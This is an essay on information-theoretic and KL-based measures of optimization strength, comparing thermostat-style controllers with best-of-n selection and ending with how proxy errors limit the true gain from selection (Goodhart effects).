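A harsher version of the game, in which the computer prints a random string other than 00000 after a wrong guess, certifies all 4 bits. No blind player can remove entropy from any starting distribution, so B is 0. This version also shows why B has to cover every starting distribution. Suppose the computer picks between 11111 and 01111 with equal chances. A player who sees the first digit is always right and removes 1 bit of entropy with 1 bit of information. A blind player is wrong half the time and adds 2.48 bits of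 entropy. If B were the best blind result from that starting distribution alone, the theorem would become 1 ≤ −2.48 + 1, which is false.

Information about the string doesn't guarantee a good result in either version. A player could see all five digits and type the opposite of each. Every guess would be wrong, even though the guesses carry 5 bits of information about the computer's string.

### Bottle caps and thermostats

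In *Selection vs Control*, Demski takes the example of a bottle cap from an essay that reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally through options. That definition excludes bottle caps, but it also excludes simple thermostats. Demski wanted to count both selection and control as kinds of optimization, so he needed a measure of "control power" to separate thermostats from bottle caps.

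Mutual information distinguishes controllers that must observe what they control from those that don't have to. A bottle cap does the same thing wherever the water is, so the mutual information between its action and the water's position is zero, however well it holds the water in. Earplugs also score zero, but noise-cancelling headphones score above zero because they must detect a sound to produce the wave that cancels it.

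If the room from the running example runs without control until its error has a variance of 5.26, switching on the rule u = −0.9x reduces the variance to 1 in one step, so the entropy falls by 1.20 bits. The room itself keeps nine tenths of any error, which can remove at most log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits per step. By the theorem, the controller therefore had at least 1.05 bits of information about the error. The weaker rule u = −0.3x removes 0.43 bits in its first step, which requires at least 0.28 bits of information. A radiator with the same effect on the error as the weaker rule also removes 0.43 bits. But with the radiator installed, the room keeps only six tenths of any error and could remove up to 0.74 bits without a controller, so the theorem gives no positive lower bound on the controller's information.

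This is close to what Demski asked for, but it has gaps. The distinction between the thermostat and the radiator comes entirely from B, so the tester must already know how the room behaves without the controller. With u = −0.9x, the theorem also establishes nothing after the first step, because the variance stays at 1 and entropy no longer falls, even though the controller is still correcting errors.

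The measure also doesn't depend on the target. A thermostat that reliably holds a nursery at 40 degrees removes as much entropy as one that holds it at 20. A thermostat's actual mutual information also may not be high, because if it only switches the heating on or off, each action carries at most 1 bit about the temperature. A controller that reads the error exactly and makes an adjustment of the same size has infinite mutual information, even if it always pushes the wrong way. High mutual information is therefore not evidence of good control, although low mutual information is good evidence that a device is more like a bottle cap.

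### What one observed bit can buy

In the guessing game, seeing the fifth digit raises the entropy removed from 2.17 bits to 5, so one more bit of observation removes 2.83 more bits of entropy. This doesn't violate the theorem, which limits the total entropy removed but not the amount removed by each additional bit of observation.

John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, made a similar conjecture about steering, meaning the ability to bring about whichever outcome someone asks for. Suppose we give a system a randomly chosen goal and let it act. Its steering, in bits, is the mutual information between goal and outcome when it chooses its actions as well as possible, which is how much we can learn about the goal from the outcome. A system with 1 bit of steering can reliably produce either of two outcomes on request. Wentworth conjectured that observing k bits adds at most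 k bits of steering.

The coin under the cup fits the conjecture. Without looking, nobody can produce heads or tails on request, so the steering is zero. Looking once gives 1 bit of observation and allows 1 bit of steering.

A password-protected display is a counterexample to the conjecture that each observed bit adds at most one bit of steering. Suppose a machine displays any million-bit message the user enters, but only if the user also enters the correct 50-bit password. Otherwise the display stays blank. A user who has to guess the password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ tries, which gives about a billionth of a bit of steering on average. A user who sees the password has a million bits of steering, so observing 50 bits has added 20,000 times as much steering as the conjecture allows. Wentworth accepted the counterexample, which grew out of a commenter's attempts to find one.

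The Touchette–Lloyd theorem still holds for this machine because it limits the entropy a user can remove, not the number of displays the user can produce. The starting state is the unknown password, which has 50 bits of entropy. A user who doesn't know the password almost always gets a blank display, and because that result is so predictable, even this user removes almost all 50 bits. Knowing the password lets the user replace the blank with a chosen message, but the display is no more predictable than before, so the entropy removed hardly changes. The number of different displays the user can produce on request, however, rises from practically one to 2 to the power of a million.

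Wentworth then asked how fast steering can grow with observation. Guessing gives a partial answer. Someone who can't see the password can guess it and act as if the guess were right. With k unknown bits, this works at least once in 2ᵏ tries, which suggests that each observed bit can at most double the steering. But in the coin example, steering rises from zero to 1 bit, and doubling zero still gives zero. A wrong guess about the coin also produces the opposite of the requested side instead of a harmless blank. The discussion didn't settle on a general limit.

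One participant objected that locks are artificial and that a little information rarely has such a large effect in the physical world. Another replied that knowing which catalyst to use for making ammonia takes few bits and leads to enormous quantities of food and explosives. The first answered that this is knowledge of how the world works, while the conjecture was about knowledge of its current state. That distinction seems right, and it matters for measurement because a controller may need very little information from its sensors if its designer has already built in a good model.

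Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculated this second kind of information for an environment with n states and m actions whose dynamics are unknown, with all possible dynamics equally likely. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal for a non-constant reward provides exactly n·log₂(m) bits about the dynamics, or 20 bits for ten states and four actions. Each of the mⁿ possible policies is the only optimal one in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal rules out all the other shares. The result requires a perfectly optimal policy, which few real controllers have.

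### Moving toward a goal

Entropy measures how predictable the result is, but a controller's user usually wants a particular result. Replacing entropy with an average score would account for this, but it would make the theorem trivial. The best open-loop controller over all starting distributions can start from the most favourable state and take the best action for it, and observation cannot improve on that score.

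An extension published in 2026 replaces entropy with the KL divergence from a goal distribution. For each starting state, the loss is D(goal‖outcome), where "outcome" is the distribution of results the policy produces from that state. The policy's total loss is the average over starting states. If the goal is certain success, the loss is log₂(1/p), where p is the chance of success. The goal can also spread probability over several results. In poker, for example, the best play with some hands is to raise, call or fold with set probabilities, because a player who always did the same thing would be easy to exploit.

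The comparison is with a blurred version of the policy, which takes each action as often as the original does but without looking at the state. The extension proves that

loss of blurred policy − loss of policy ≤ I(X;A) + correction

The best blind policy loses no more than the blurred one, so the inequality still holds when its loss replaces the blurred policy's. The correction is necessary because the difference in loss averages a log-ratio over the goal distribution, whereas the mutual information limits the average over outcomes that actually happen. The two averages are equal if the policy meets its goal exactly, and the correction is then zero. Otherwise, the correction can grow roughly with the square root of the remaining loss.

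Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone wants to go out with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it doesn't. They can also stay at home. Without information about the weather, the best they can do is go out every day and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time in either weather has a loss of 0.01 bits. The correction in this example is at most 0.08 bits, so the policy must have at least 0.91 bits of information about the weather. The true minimum for a policy this good is 0.92 bits.

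The original theorem doesn't establish that the controller must observe anything here. Staying at home every day makes failure certain, so the outcome has no entropy. B is therefore 1 bit, the full entropy of the weather, which is more than the 0.92 bits the successful policy removes.

The extension's baseline is also easier to compute than B, which requires a search over all starting distributions. The baseline is the best blind loss from the actual starting distribution, and an iterative calculation can approximate it with a known limit on the error, provided that every outcome in the goal distribution is possible from every starting state. The extension is an informal post, and its author reports significant help from two language models with the proofs, so it deserves more checking than the 2004 theorem. The umbrella figures come from a direct calculation, so they don't depend on those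 proofs.

### The data-rate theorem

For unstable systems, the minimum information has a simple form. Consider an error that follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), with a above 1 and no disturbances. An open-loop action moves every possible error by the same amount and does nothing about the stretching by a factor of a. The entropy therefore rises by log₂(a) bits at each step, whatever the action, and B is −log₂(a). To keep the entropy from rising, a controller needs

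I(X;A) ≥ log₂(a)

bits per step. For the unstable room from the previous section, with a = 1.2, that is 0.26 bits.

Suppose the controller knows only that the error lies in a certain range, which grows by a factor of 1.2 each step. After three steps the range is 1.2³ = 1.73 times as wide. A yes-or-no reading that shows which half contains the error then cuts the width to 0.86 of its starting value, so the range shrinks over time. With a reading every four steps, the range grows by a factor of 2.07 between readings, and halving it still leaves it 1.04 times as wide as before. One bit every three steps is 0.33 bits per step, above the theorem's minimum of 0.26, and one every four is 0.25, just below it.

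Touchette and Lloyd applied the same argument to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow from step to step. In a later simulation, they held the logistic map, a standard chaotic system, near an unstable balance point by slightly adjusting one parameter. The instability returned when they switched the controller off. Small errors near that point grow by a factor of 1.78 per step, so the controller must observe at least 0.83 bits per step to hold the system there. In Stein's example, the X-29 aircraft, pitch errors grew by a factor of e every sixth of a second, so the controller had to observe at least 8.7 bits per second.

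The general result, known as the data-rate theorem, covers a sensor that communicates with the controller over a limited channel. Martins and Dahleh state the condition as

C > Σ log₂|p|

where C is the channel's capacity, the highest rate in bits per step at which it can carry information reliably, and the sum covers the unstable poles p. The channel need not be digital. For an analog link with normally distributed noise, the unstable room's requirement of 0.26 bits means that the signal's power must be more than 0.44 times the noise power.

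For some channels, enough capacity keeps the error under control in one sense but not in another. Martins and Dahleh note that keeping the average squared error finite may require a stricter notion of capacity. Suppose the unstable room's thermometer is perfect but each reading has a 75% chance of getting lost. Any reading that arrives carries unlimited information, so the channel has enough capacity. But each lost reading multiplies the squared error by at least 1.44, and long runs of losses are common enough that the average squared error grows without limit (0.75 × 1.44 is above 1). Keeping it finite would require a loss rate below 69%.

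### Information left over for rejecting disturbances

The data-rate theorem gives the price of stability alone. Martins and Dahleh showed that only the capacity left over can reduce the effect of disturbances. Let R₋ be the attenuated part of Bode's integral, in bits and without its minus sign. Then

R₋ ≤ C − Σ log₂|p|

The proof assumes a linear system and normally distributed disturbances, but the controller and the sensor's encoding can be nonlinear. Attenuation therefore requires information, in addition to the amplification that Bode's integral implies.

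In the original room, the rule u = −0.9x has R₋ = 0.42 bits and there are no unstable poles, so the channel must carry at least 0.42 bits per step. In the unstable room, the rule u = −1.2x has R₋ = 0.30 bits. The channel must carry these 0.30 bits plus 0.26 bits for stability, a total of 0.56 bits per step. If it carried only 0.30 bits, stabilizing the room would leave 0.04 bits for rejecting disturbances.

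These are minimum rates, and a controller that has to work with ordinary noisy readings may need more. For a thermometer with normally distributed noise, we can calculate the result exactly. Suppose each reading adds R bits to what earlier readings have already shown, and the controller uses all of them as well as possible. Each reading divides the controller's uncertainty about the error, measured as a variance, by 4ᴿ. The next step multiplies what is left by a² and adds a new disturbance of variance 1. The error variance V therefore settles where V = a²V/4ᴿ + 1, or

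V = 1/(1 − a²/4ᴿ)

| New information per reading (bits) | Error variance, a = 0.9 | Error variance, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 2.34 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 2.15 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 3.57 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

In the original room, the first half bit per step gives most of the improvement. One bit per step gives an improvement of 6.2 decibels, compared with 7.2 for a controller that reads the error perfectly. In the unstable room, the error still grows without limit at 0.25 bits per step, but 0.3 bits is enough for it to settle. A sensor's data rate is therefore a poor guide to a controller's strength. A digital thermometer that sends 12 bits per reading has far more capacity than a controller could use in either room.

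## Putting a selector and a controller on one scale

A controller's equivalent n is the number of candidates best-of-n selection would need to shift the distribution of outcomes as far from its baseline as the controller does. KL divergence is the usual measure of this shift because it can compare any two distributions, even when no candidates were drawn.

The conversion starts with a choice of outcome, such as the temperature error at one moment. The next step is to compute the KL divergence of the controlled outcomes from the uncontrolled ones, in nats. The equivalent n is then the solution of

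ln n − 1 + 1/n = KL

The left side is the best-of-n formula for continuous scores, slightly rearranged. Here n does not have to be a whole number. Once the KL divergence passes about 3 nats, the 1/n term hardly matters, so n is close to e^(KL+1) and each extra nat multiplies it by about 2.7.

### The error at one moment

In the running example, the rule u = −0.9x reduces the variance of the error from 5.26 to 1. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the KL divergence is

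½·(r − 1 − ln r)

where r is the controlled variance divided by the uncontrolled one. Here r is 0.19, which gives 0.43 nats and an equivalent n of 2.97.

As a direct check, we can draw three independent errors from the uncontrolled room and keep the one closest to zero. Its mean squared error is 1.01, almost the same as the controller's. So at a single moment, the best possible controller for this room does about as well as picking the best of three independent draws.

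Other ways of calculating the equivalent n give slightly different values, because the controlled errors don't follow exactly the distribution that best-of-n would produce. The average Yudkowsky score of the controlled error exceeds that of a single draw by 0.72 nats. The excess is 0.50 for best-of-2 and 0.83 for best-of-3, so the equivalent n is between 2 and 3. Matching the largest log-ratio gives an equivalent n of 2.3.

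The formula assumes a continuous outcome. Suppose the owner only asks whether the error is below 2 units. Control raises the chance of that from 62% to 95%. This is a KL divergence of 0.32 nats, for which the formula gives an n of 2.5. But best-of-n fails only if all n draws fail, so matching the controller's 4.6% failure rate takes an n of 3.2. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula overstates the KL divergence of best-of-n for discrete outcomes, so solving it for n gives too low an answer.

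Like KL divergence, the conversion does not show whether a change is for better or worse. If an electrician wires the heater backwards, so that u = +0.05x, the variance rises to 10.3 and the room is worse off, but the equivalent n is 1.8.

### Charging for a whole path

A controller acts at every step, so a comparison at one moment leaves out most of what it does. We can instead treat the whole path as the outcome. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) develops a theory of control that also uses KL divergence to measure how much the controller intervenes. At each step, the controller chooses a probability distribution for the next state. Its penalty is the KL divergence of that distribution from the passive dynamics (what the system would do by itself), plus a penalty for being in a bad state.

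His simplest example is a fair coin that the controller can bias, where heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.50 on average. Making it always land tails costs ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is more than the heads would have cost. The best choice is to reduce the chance of heads to 0.27, for a total of 0.38. In general the best controller multiplies each passive probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the future cost of that state. This is a tilted distribution, like the one that soft best-of-n approaches. (Todorov's own reason for the KL cost was that it makes the equations for the best actions linear, and so much faster to solve.)

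When the state is continuous and the noise is normal, Todorov's controller can shift the next state's bell curve but can't change its shape. A shift of u gives a KL divergence of u²/(2σ²) nats from the uncontrolled distribution, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The KL divergence for whole paths is the sum of these per-step divergences, averaged over controlled paths.

In the running example σ² is 1 and the controller shifts the next error by 0.9x. The controlled error has variance 1, so the average cost is

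½ × 0.81 × 1 = 0.405 nats per step

Over 100 steps this comes to 40.5 nats, if the controlled and uncontrolled paths start from the same error. Best-of-n selection would need an n of about 10¹⁸ to reach the same value.

The same controller in the same room therefore has a strength of 3 or a billion billion, depending on which outcome is measured. The larger figure depends on every detail of the path, including details that wouldn't matter to anyone in the room.

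Path KL also increases with wasted effort, since with this noise it is exactly half the variance of the control action. The rules u = −0.5x and u = −1.3x both leave an error variance of 1.19, but the first has a path KL of 0.15 nats per step and the second 1.01. Over 100 steps, their equivalent n is 8 million and 10⁴⁴. The second rule therefore looks far stronger, although it overcorrects, is closer to instability, and keeps the room no closer to its target.

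Path KL has an advantage when the system is unstable. In the room whose error grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, the variance without control keeps growing. The equivalent n of the rule u = −1.2x, calculated from the error at a single moment, therefore rises from about 14 after ten steps to about 95 after twenty, while the rule's path KL stays at 0.72 nats per step.

Todorov acknowledges that an action's KL cost depends on the amount of noise. The cost is higher when the same change was less likely to happen by chance, and in a system with little noise almost any deliberate change was very unlikely. Moving a temperature by 1 unit in one step has a KL cost of half a nat if the noise variance is 1, 50 nats if it is 0.01, and infinity if there is no noise. A heater that raises the temperature of a perfectly predictable room by one degree would therefore have an infinite equivalent n.

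### What selection needs for the same result

The figure of 10¹⁸ applies to imitating the controlled path in full, but an owner who wants a comfortable room would accept any path with an equally small error. Suppose we run the uncontrolled room many times, for 100 steps each, and keep a run whose mean squared error is 1.

Chetrite and Touchette (2015), in *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes*, showed that if we keep only the long runs in which some time-average took an unusual value, those runs behave like runs of a different process. Of all steady processes for which that value is typical, this one has the lowest KL divergence per unit of time from the original. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length, at a rate equal to that divergence.

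To find this process for the room, reweight every path by exp(−θ/2 × the sum of its squared errors). The uncontrolled error has power 1/(1.81 − 1.8·cos ω) at frequency ω, and the reweighting adds θ to the denominator. The variance becomes

V = 1/√((1.81 + θ)² − 1.8²)

which equals 1 when θ is 0.249. The KL divergence per step is then

½·[ln((1.81 + θ + 1/V)/2) − θV] = 0.088 nats

or 8.8 nats for 100 steps. The best-of-n formula turns this into about 18,000 runs. Estimating the tail of the mean squared error directly gives a little over 20,000, so the formula works well here.

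Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved a general rule of this kind in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution by drawing samples from another and reweighting them. It needs roughly e^KL samples, and with far fewer it is likely to fail. The rule is approximate because the log-ratio of the two distributions varies from sample to sample, and the number of samples needed can differ from e^KL by a factor of the exponential of that variation. For the selected runs, e^KL is 6,600, about a third of the direct estimate. For the full controlled path, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 10.7 nats, so the number of samples needed could differ from 10¹⁸ by four or five powers of ten.

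Selection reaches a mean squared error of 1 with about a fifth of the controller's KL divergence because it can keep lucky noise. The selected runs behave like a room that follows

x(t+1) = 0.59x(t) + noise of variance 0.65

The room seems to correct part of its error and to have milder weather, but only because the selector has discarded the runs with storms. A controller cannot choose the weather, so it can reduce the error only by correcting it.

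Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, raise this point against Todorov's original scheme, in which the controller may choose any distribution for the next state. In their version of one of his examples, a car climbs a hill in wind and rain, and the mathematically optimal solution would "modify the weather". They divide the state into a part that the controller can influence and a part that it can't, and hold the probabilities for the second part fixed. The resulting optimal controller is harder to compute, but it could be built.

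The gap depends partly on timing. Chetrite and Touchette show that, for noise that acts continuously, a controller that acts through the same channels as the noise can reproduce the selected process by changing only the drift, with the same KL divergence. In the running example, the controller acts once per step, before the disturbance arrives. If it could measure each disturbance as it built up and counteract it during the step, it could in principle match the selected runs with a KL divergence of 0.088 nats.

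| Mean squared error | Controller's path KL per step (nats) | Selection's path KL per step (nats) | Runs needed by selection, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 0.070 | 0.043 | about 200 |
| 1.19 | 0.149 | 0.068 | about 2,400 |
| 1.00 | 0.405 | 0.088 | about 18,000 |
| 0.50 | impossible | 0.206 | about 2.4 billion |

No controller without a forecast of the disturbances can achieve the result in the last row, but a selector can do so by waiting for an exceptionally calm run.

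Every entry in the last column grows exponentially with the length of the path. To match the controller for 200 steps, selection needs about 120 million runs, and for 1,000 steps about 4 × 10³⁸. The controller needs one run however long the path is. In the unstable room, even finding runs that stay near the target takes ln 1.2 nats per step, or 0.26 bits. This equals the minimum information rate that the data-rate theorem requires of a controller, so each bit the controller would have to observe doubles the number of runs the selector needs.

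Low noise makes direct selection worse. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) simulated a two-variable system and estimated the chance that noise would carry it past a threshold. As the noise strength fell from 1 to 0.1, the chance fell from about 1 in 800 to 4 in 10²², so plain sampling would almost never produce the event. The standard remedy is to steer the simulation by shifting the noise toward the likeliest route to the event, then correct the estimate for the shift.

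Selection can avoid needing exponentially many runs if it acts during a run instead of only at the end. Chatterjee and Diaconis mention methods that copy promising simulations partway through and drop the others. Suppose a simulator of the room draws two possible next errors at each step and continues from the one closer to zero. That takes 200 draws for 100 steps and gives a mean squared error below 1. This requires rewinding the room and its weather by one step to try again, which is easy in a simulator but impossible in a real house.

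### Candidates for a common currency

The equivalent n is based on KL divergence, but other quantities from earlier sections could be used instead. The table compares the two running examples.

| Currency | Best-of-16 | Controlled room |
|---|---|---|
| Excess Yudkowsky score | 3.43 bits | 1.04 bits at one moment |
| KL divergence | 2.65 bits | 0.61 bits at one moment, 58 bits over 100 steps |
| Entropy removed | 0.91 bits | 1.20 bits at one moment |
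| Expected score gained | 1.77 points | 4.26 squared units |
| Samples used | 16 draws | 1 run |

Even with the outcome fixed at one moment, best-of-16 is stronger by KL divergence, while the controller is stronger by entropy reduction. Best-of-16 mostly moves the scores up, which entropy doesn't measure, whereas the controller only narrows a distribution that was already centred on the target.

Rank-based bits, such as Yudkowsky's score, can be computed without agreeing on how much worse an error of three degrees is than an error of one. But they measure how rare a result is, which may have little to do with how hard it was to get. One critic in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more bits.

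Ranks also can't be added up over time, a problem that *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes. A ranking of states doesn't determine whether one hour at three degrees off target is better than three hours at one degree off. We could judge each run by its final, best or worst state, but each choice favours a different controller. For example, judging by the best state favours a controller that reaches the target once and then drifts away.

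A ranking can't always compare two gambles either. One controller might produce the best or the third-best outcome with equal probability, while another produces the second-best outcome nine times in ten and the fourth-best otherwise. Choosing between them requires numerical values. A baseline distribution can supply them by turning each rank into a number of bits, but summing those bits over time means maximizing a numerical reward, which the ranking was meant to avoid. The essay gives this as a reason to doubt that rankings are enough.

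KL divergence adds up over the steps of a path, doesn't depend on units, and can be read in practice as the logarithm of a number of samples. But it doesn't distinguish useful change from useless change, as the backwards heater and the overcorrecting rule showed. Gao and colleagues, whose experiments come in the next section, warn against comparing different methods of optimization by KL divergence alone.

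Entropy removed is a suitable measure of a controller's strength, and the Touchette–Lloyd theorem relates it to the information the controller must have. But it does not account for the target, and it depends on what the observer already knows, as the room example's 1.20 bits showed.

The owner cares about the expected gain in score, but one gain is in points of sharpness and the other is in squared degrees, so they can't be compared directly. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of its baseline score removes the units and gives 1.77 for best-of-16 and 0.57 for the controller. This comparison is unfair to the controller because its score is minus the squared error, which cannot rise above zero. Even a controller that removed all error would get only 0.71.

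The number of samples and the energy used are the easiest quantities to observe. They matter for cost, but they measure what a selector or controller uses rather than what it achieves. A photographer who takes a thousand identical shots gains nothing from the extra samples, and a heater beside an open window uses more energy than one in a closed room. A controller always uses one sample, and its work goes into sensing and acting.

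### The search for a universal measure

Claude Shannon precisely defined the amount of information in a message, and researchers in agent theory have hoped to do the same for the amount of optimization in a process. John Wentworth, whose conjecture about steering came up in the previous section, made one attempt in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), where he rewrote the pursuit of any goal as a kind of data compression.

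An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely outcomes and long ones to unlikely outcomes, so an outcome with probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits. Wentworth chooses q to reflect preferences instead of beliefs. If u(x) is the utility of outcome x, he sets

q(x) = 2^(α·u(x)) / Z

where α is any positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Good outcomes then have short descriptions. The average description length equals a constant minus α times the expected utility, so making the world easier to describe in this code is the same as maximizing expected utility.

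The average length also splits into two parts:

average length = entropy of the outcome + KL divergence of the outcome from q

The KL divergence here measures how far the outcome is from the optimizer's target, whereas the one used to calculate the equivalent n measures distance from the baseline.

Suppose the room's owner has a utility for which q is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the units used so far, the error takes an average of 5.12 bits to describe without control and 2.05 bits with it. Control saves 3.07 bits, 1.20 from lower entropy and 1.88 from a smaller distance to q. The total saving would fall if the thermostat held the room steadily at the wrong temperature, but the saving from entropy would not.

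The factor α is arbitrary because utilities have no natural scale. Doubling all of someone's utilities leaves their choices unchanged, but it doubles the savings in this formula, so the same controller in the same room would now save 6.15 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made this objection in general terms. One extra "bit" in Wentworth's sense is one extra unit of utility, in whatever units the owner picked. Wentworth had pointed out the free factor himself. He wanted a better foundation for theories of agents more than a measuring instrument, and he speculated that negentropy, roughly a shortage of entropy, might one day replace money as the standard resource in such theories.

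*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also tries weighting the baseline probabilities by how much better each outcome is than the worst one. This removes the dependence on scale. But if we add a catastrophe that never happens and give it an enormously negative utility, the measured strength of any optimization falls toward zero, because nearly all the value then comes from avoiding the catastrophe, which would not happen even without an optimizer.

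A sequel in August 2023 wrote down what a measure based on utility should satisfy. It should

- change continuously as the probabilities and utilities change
- stay the same if someone multiplies all the utilities by a positive number
- stay the same if someone adds a constant to all of them
- be zero if the optimizer leaves expected utility unchanged
- be higher whenever expected utility is higher
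- average correctly, so that a half-and-half mixture of two actions scores halfway between them.

There was also an informal condition that the measure be interesting and not weird.

The sequel proved that a measure can meet all six formal conditions only if it is expected utility with a new zero and a new scale. One such measure divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. If the room's owner values the room at minus the squared error and picks errors of 0 and 5 as the fixed points, the controller scores 4.26/25, or 0.17. With errors of 0 and 10, it scores 0.04. The six conditions don't contradict each other, but measures that meet them add little to expected utility, and the choice of fixed points makes the scale arbitrary again. The proof doesn't quite rule out a cleverer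 choice of scale that would make such a measure interesting.

Older proposals fail at least one condition. Yudkowsky's score can be higher for the worse of two actions. Suppose three baseline outcomes are equally likely and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. Tossing a coin between the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. In 2012, Alex Altair suggested measuring the change in expected utility relative to its current size. By that measure, the room's controller gains 81%. If the owner adds 100 to every utility, which changes no preference, the gain falls to 4.5%.

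The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the condition on averages. His measure is the smallest disturbance of the baseline, in KL divergence, that would do at least as well as the optimizer did. Any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't count. The sequel showed that his measure, with a matching rule for changes that make things worse, satisfies the other five conditions.

Garrabrant's version takes the KL divergence of the baseline from the new distribution, which is the reverse of the usual order here. A trick that makes a fair coin always land heads therefore scores infinity instead of 1 bit.

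For the room, the usual order gives a smallest sufficient disturbance of 0.43 nats at a single moment, which is exactly what the controller caused. Over a path, the smallest is 0.088 nats per step, which is what selection caused, while the controller caused 0.405. Garrabrant's measure would treat the difference of 0.317 as waste, but a controller that acts once per step could not have avoided it. A fairer version would use a constraint like Bušić and Meyn's to consider only disturbances the device could have produced, but it would need a model of the device.

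One reader of the sequel objected to the conditions by comparing getting a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it, supposing that the job pays more. A measure that rises with expected utility must give the job more credit, even though the robbery might be much harder to pull off. The reply was that people may want to credit only useful optimization. No formula can settle this disagreement, because it is about whether strength means the difficulty of a result or its value.

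Researchers have not since agreed on one measure. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, states on its page *Optimization* that there is no agreement on what optimization is, either formally or intuitively. The group lists several kinds of strength, including bits, power (optimization per unit of time), robustness, expected utility, and retargetability (how easily someone can point the system at a different goal). In these terms, the room's 0.405 nats per step would be a measure of power, and its sensitivity function would describe its robustness. A thermostat with a dial is highly retargetable, and so is a best-of-n selector that accepts any scoring rule.

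The 2026 extension of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, described in the previous section, measures a policy by its KL divergence from a goal distribution, with the goal as the first argument. This approach doesn't require a scale for utility, but someone must choose how sharply the goal distribution peaks. For an owner who starts from a utility function, this is the same as choosing α. With a sharper peak, the same three-degree error adds more bits to the divergence.

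## Predicting when pressure on a proxy backfires

The measures so far describe how strongly an optimizer pushes on the score it uses. If that score is only a proxy, anyone relying on it also needs to predict the true score, the quantity that matters. That prediction depends on both the optimizer's strength and the proxy's errors: how large they are, how often extreme ones occur, and whether the optimizer's actions change them.

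### When error only dilutes the gain

In the simplest model, the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise. If the true score and the noise are both normal with variance 1, the proxy score has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Best-of-16 raises a normal score by 1.77 standard deviations on average, so it raises the proxy score by 2.50. Half of that gain is noise, so the true score rises by 1.25.

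Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. For normal scores,

rise in true score = rise in proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

The fraction of the proxy's gain that carries over to the true score is never negative, so more selection never lowers the expected true score. With 1,024 candidates, the proxy rises by 4.59 and the true score by 2.30. The fraction is smaller when the proxy is noisier. If the noise has variance 9, best-of-16 raises the proxy by 5.58 but the true score by only 0.56.

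A photographer who trusts such a proxy will overestimate the winning shot, much as the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the prize's value. But the winner is still better on average than a random shot. In this model, the average rise in the true score equals the true score's standard deviation times its correlation with the proxy times the gain of best-of-n for standard normal scores. A tester could therefore measure the correlation on ordinary shots and forecast the result for any n. The forecast fails if the relation between proxy and true score differs for extreme shots.

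### Rare, very large errors

Suppose a camera's sharpness score is correct for 999 shots in 1,000. In the remaining one, a sensor fault covers the picture with speckle, which the scoring program counts as fine detail, giving the shot a score far above any correct score. Faults are equally likely in good and bad shots, and faulty scores vary so widely that true sharpness has no effect on which faulty shot scores highest. If the true scores are standard normal, the winner's expected true score is the usual best-of-n gain multiplied by 0.999ⁿ, the probability that none of the n shots is faulty.

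| n | Chance that the winner is faulty | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.20 |
| 128 | 12% | 2.28 |
| 256 | 23% | 2.19 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 1.17 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 0.06 |

The true score peaks when n is about 130, then falls toward the score of a single random shot. The proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising, so neither shows where the peak is.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results about how errors in a proxy affect selection. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential curve, as a power law's does. Suppose an optimizer accepts only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true score and has a sufficiently heavier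 tail, the expected true score returns to its baseline as the threshold rises without limit, because an enormous proxy score is then nearly always the result of one enormous error. If the error has a light enough tail and the true score has no upper limit, the expected true score increases without limit as the threshold rises.

Limiting the KL divergence does not prevent the bad outcome. Kwa and colleagues showed that, for any heavy-tailed score, an optimizer can raise the average by any amount with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It only has to produce outputs that score above some very high level t slightly more often, with a probability proportional to 1/t. In the earlier power-law example, an optimizer gained 17 standard deviations with a KL divergence of about 0.03 bits. If the power law describes the proxy's errors, nearly all of that gain can be error. At that KL divergence, the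 bound for sub-Gaussian scores allows a normally distributed true score to rise by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

Limiting n gives some protection that limiting KL divergence does not. Best-of-16 can make an output at most sixteen times as likely as it was before selection, so if one photograph in a thousand is faulty, it picks a faulty one at most 1.6% of the time. Another optimizer with the same KL divergence, 1.84 nats, could pick a faulty one 36% of the time.

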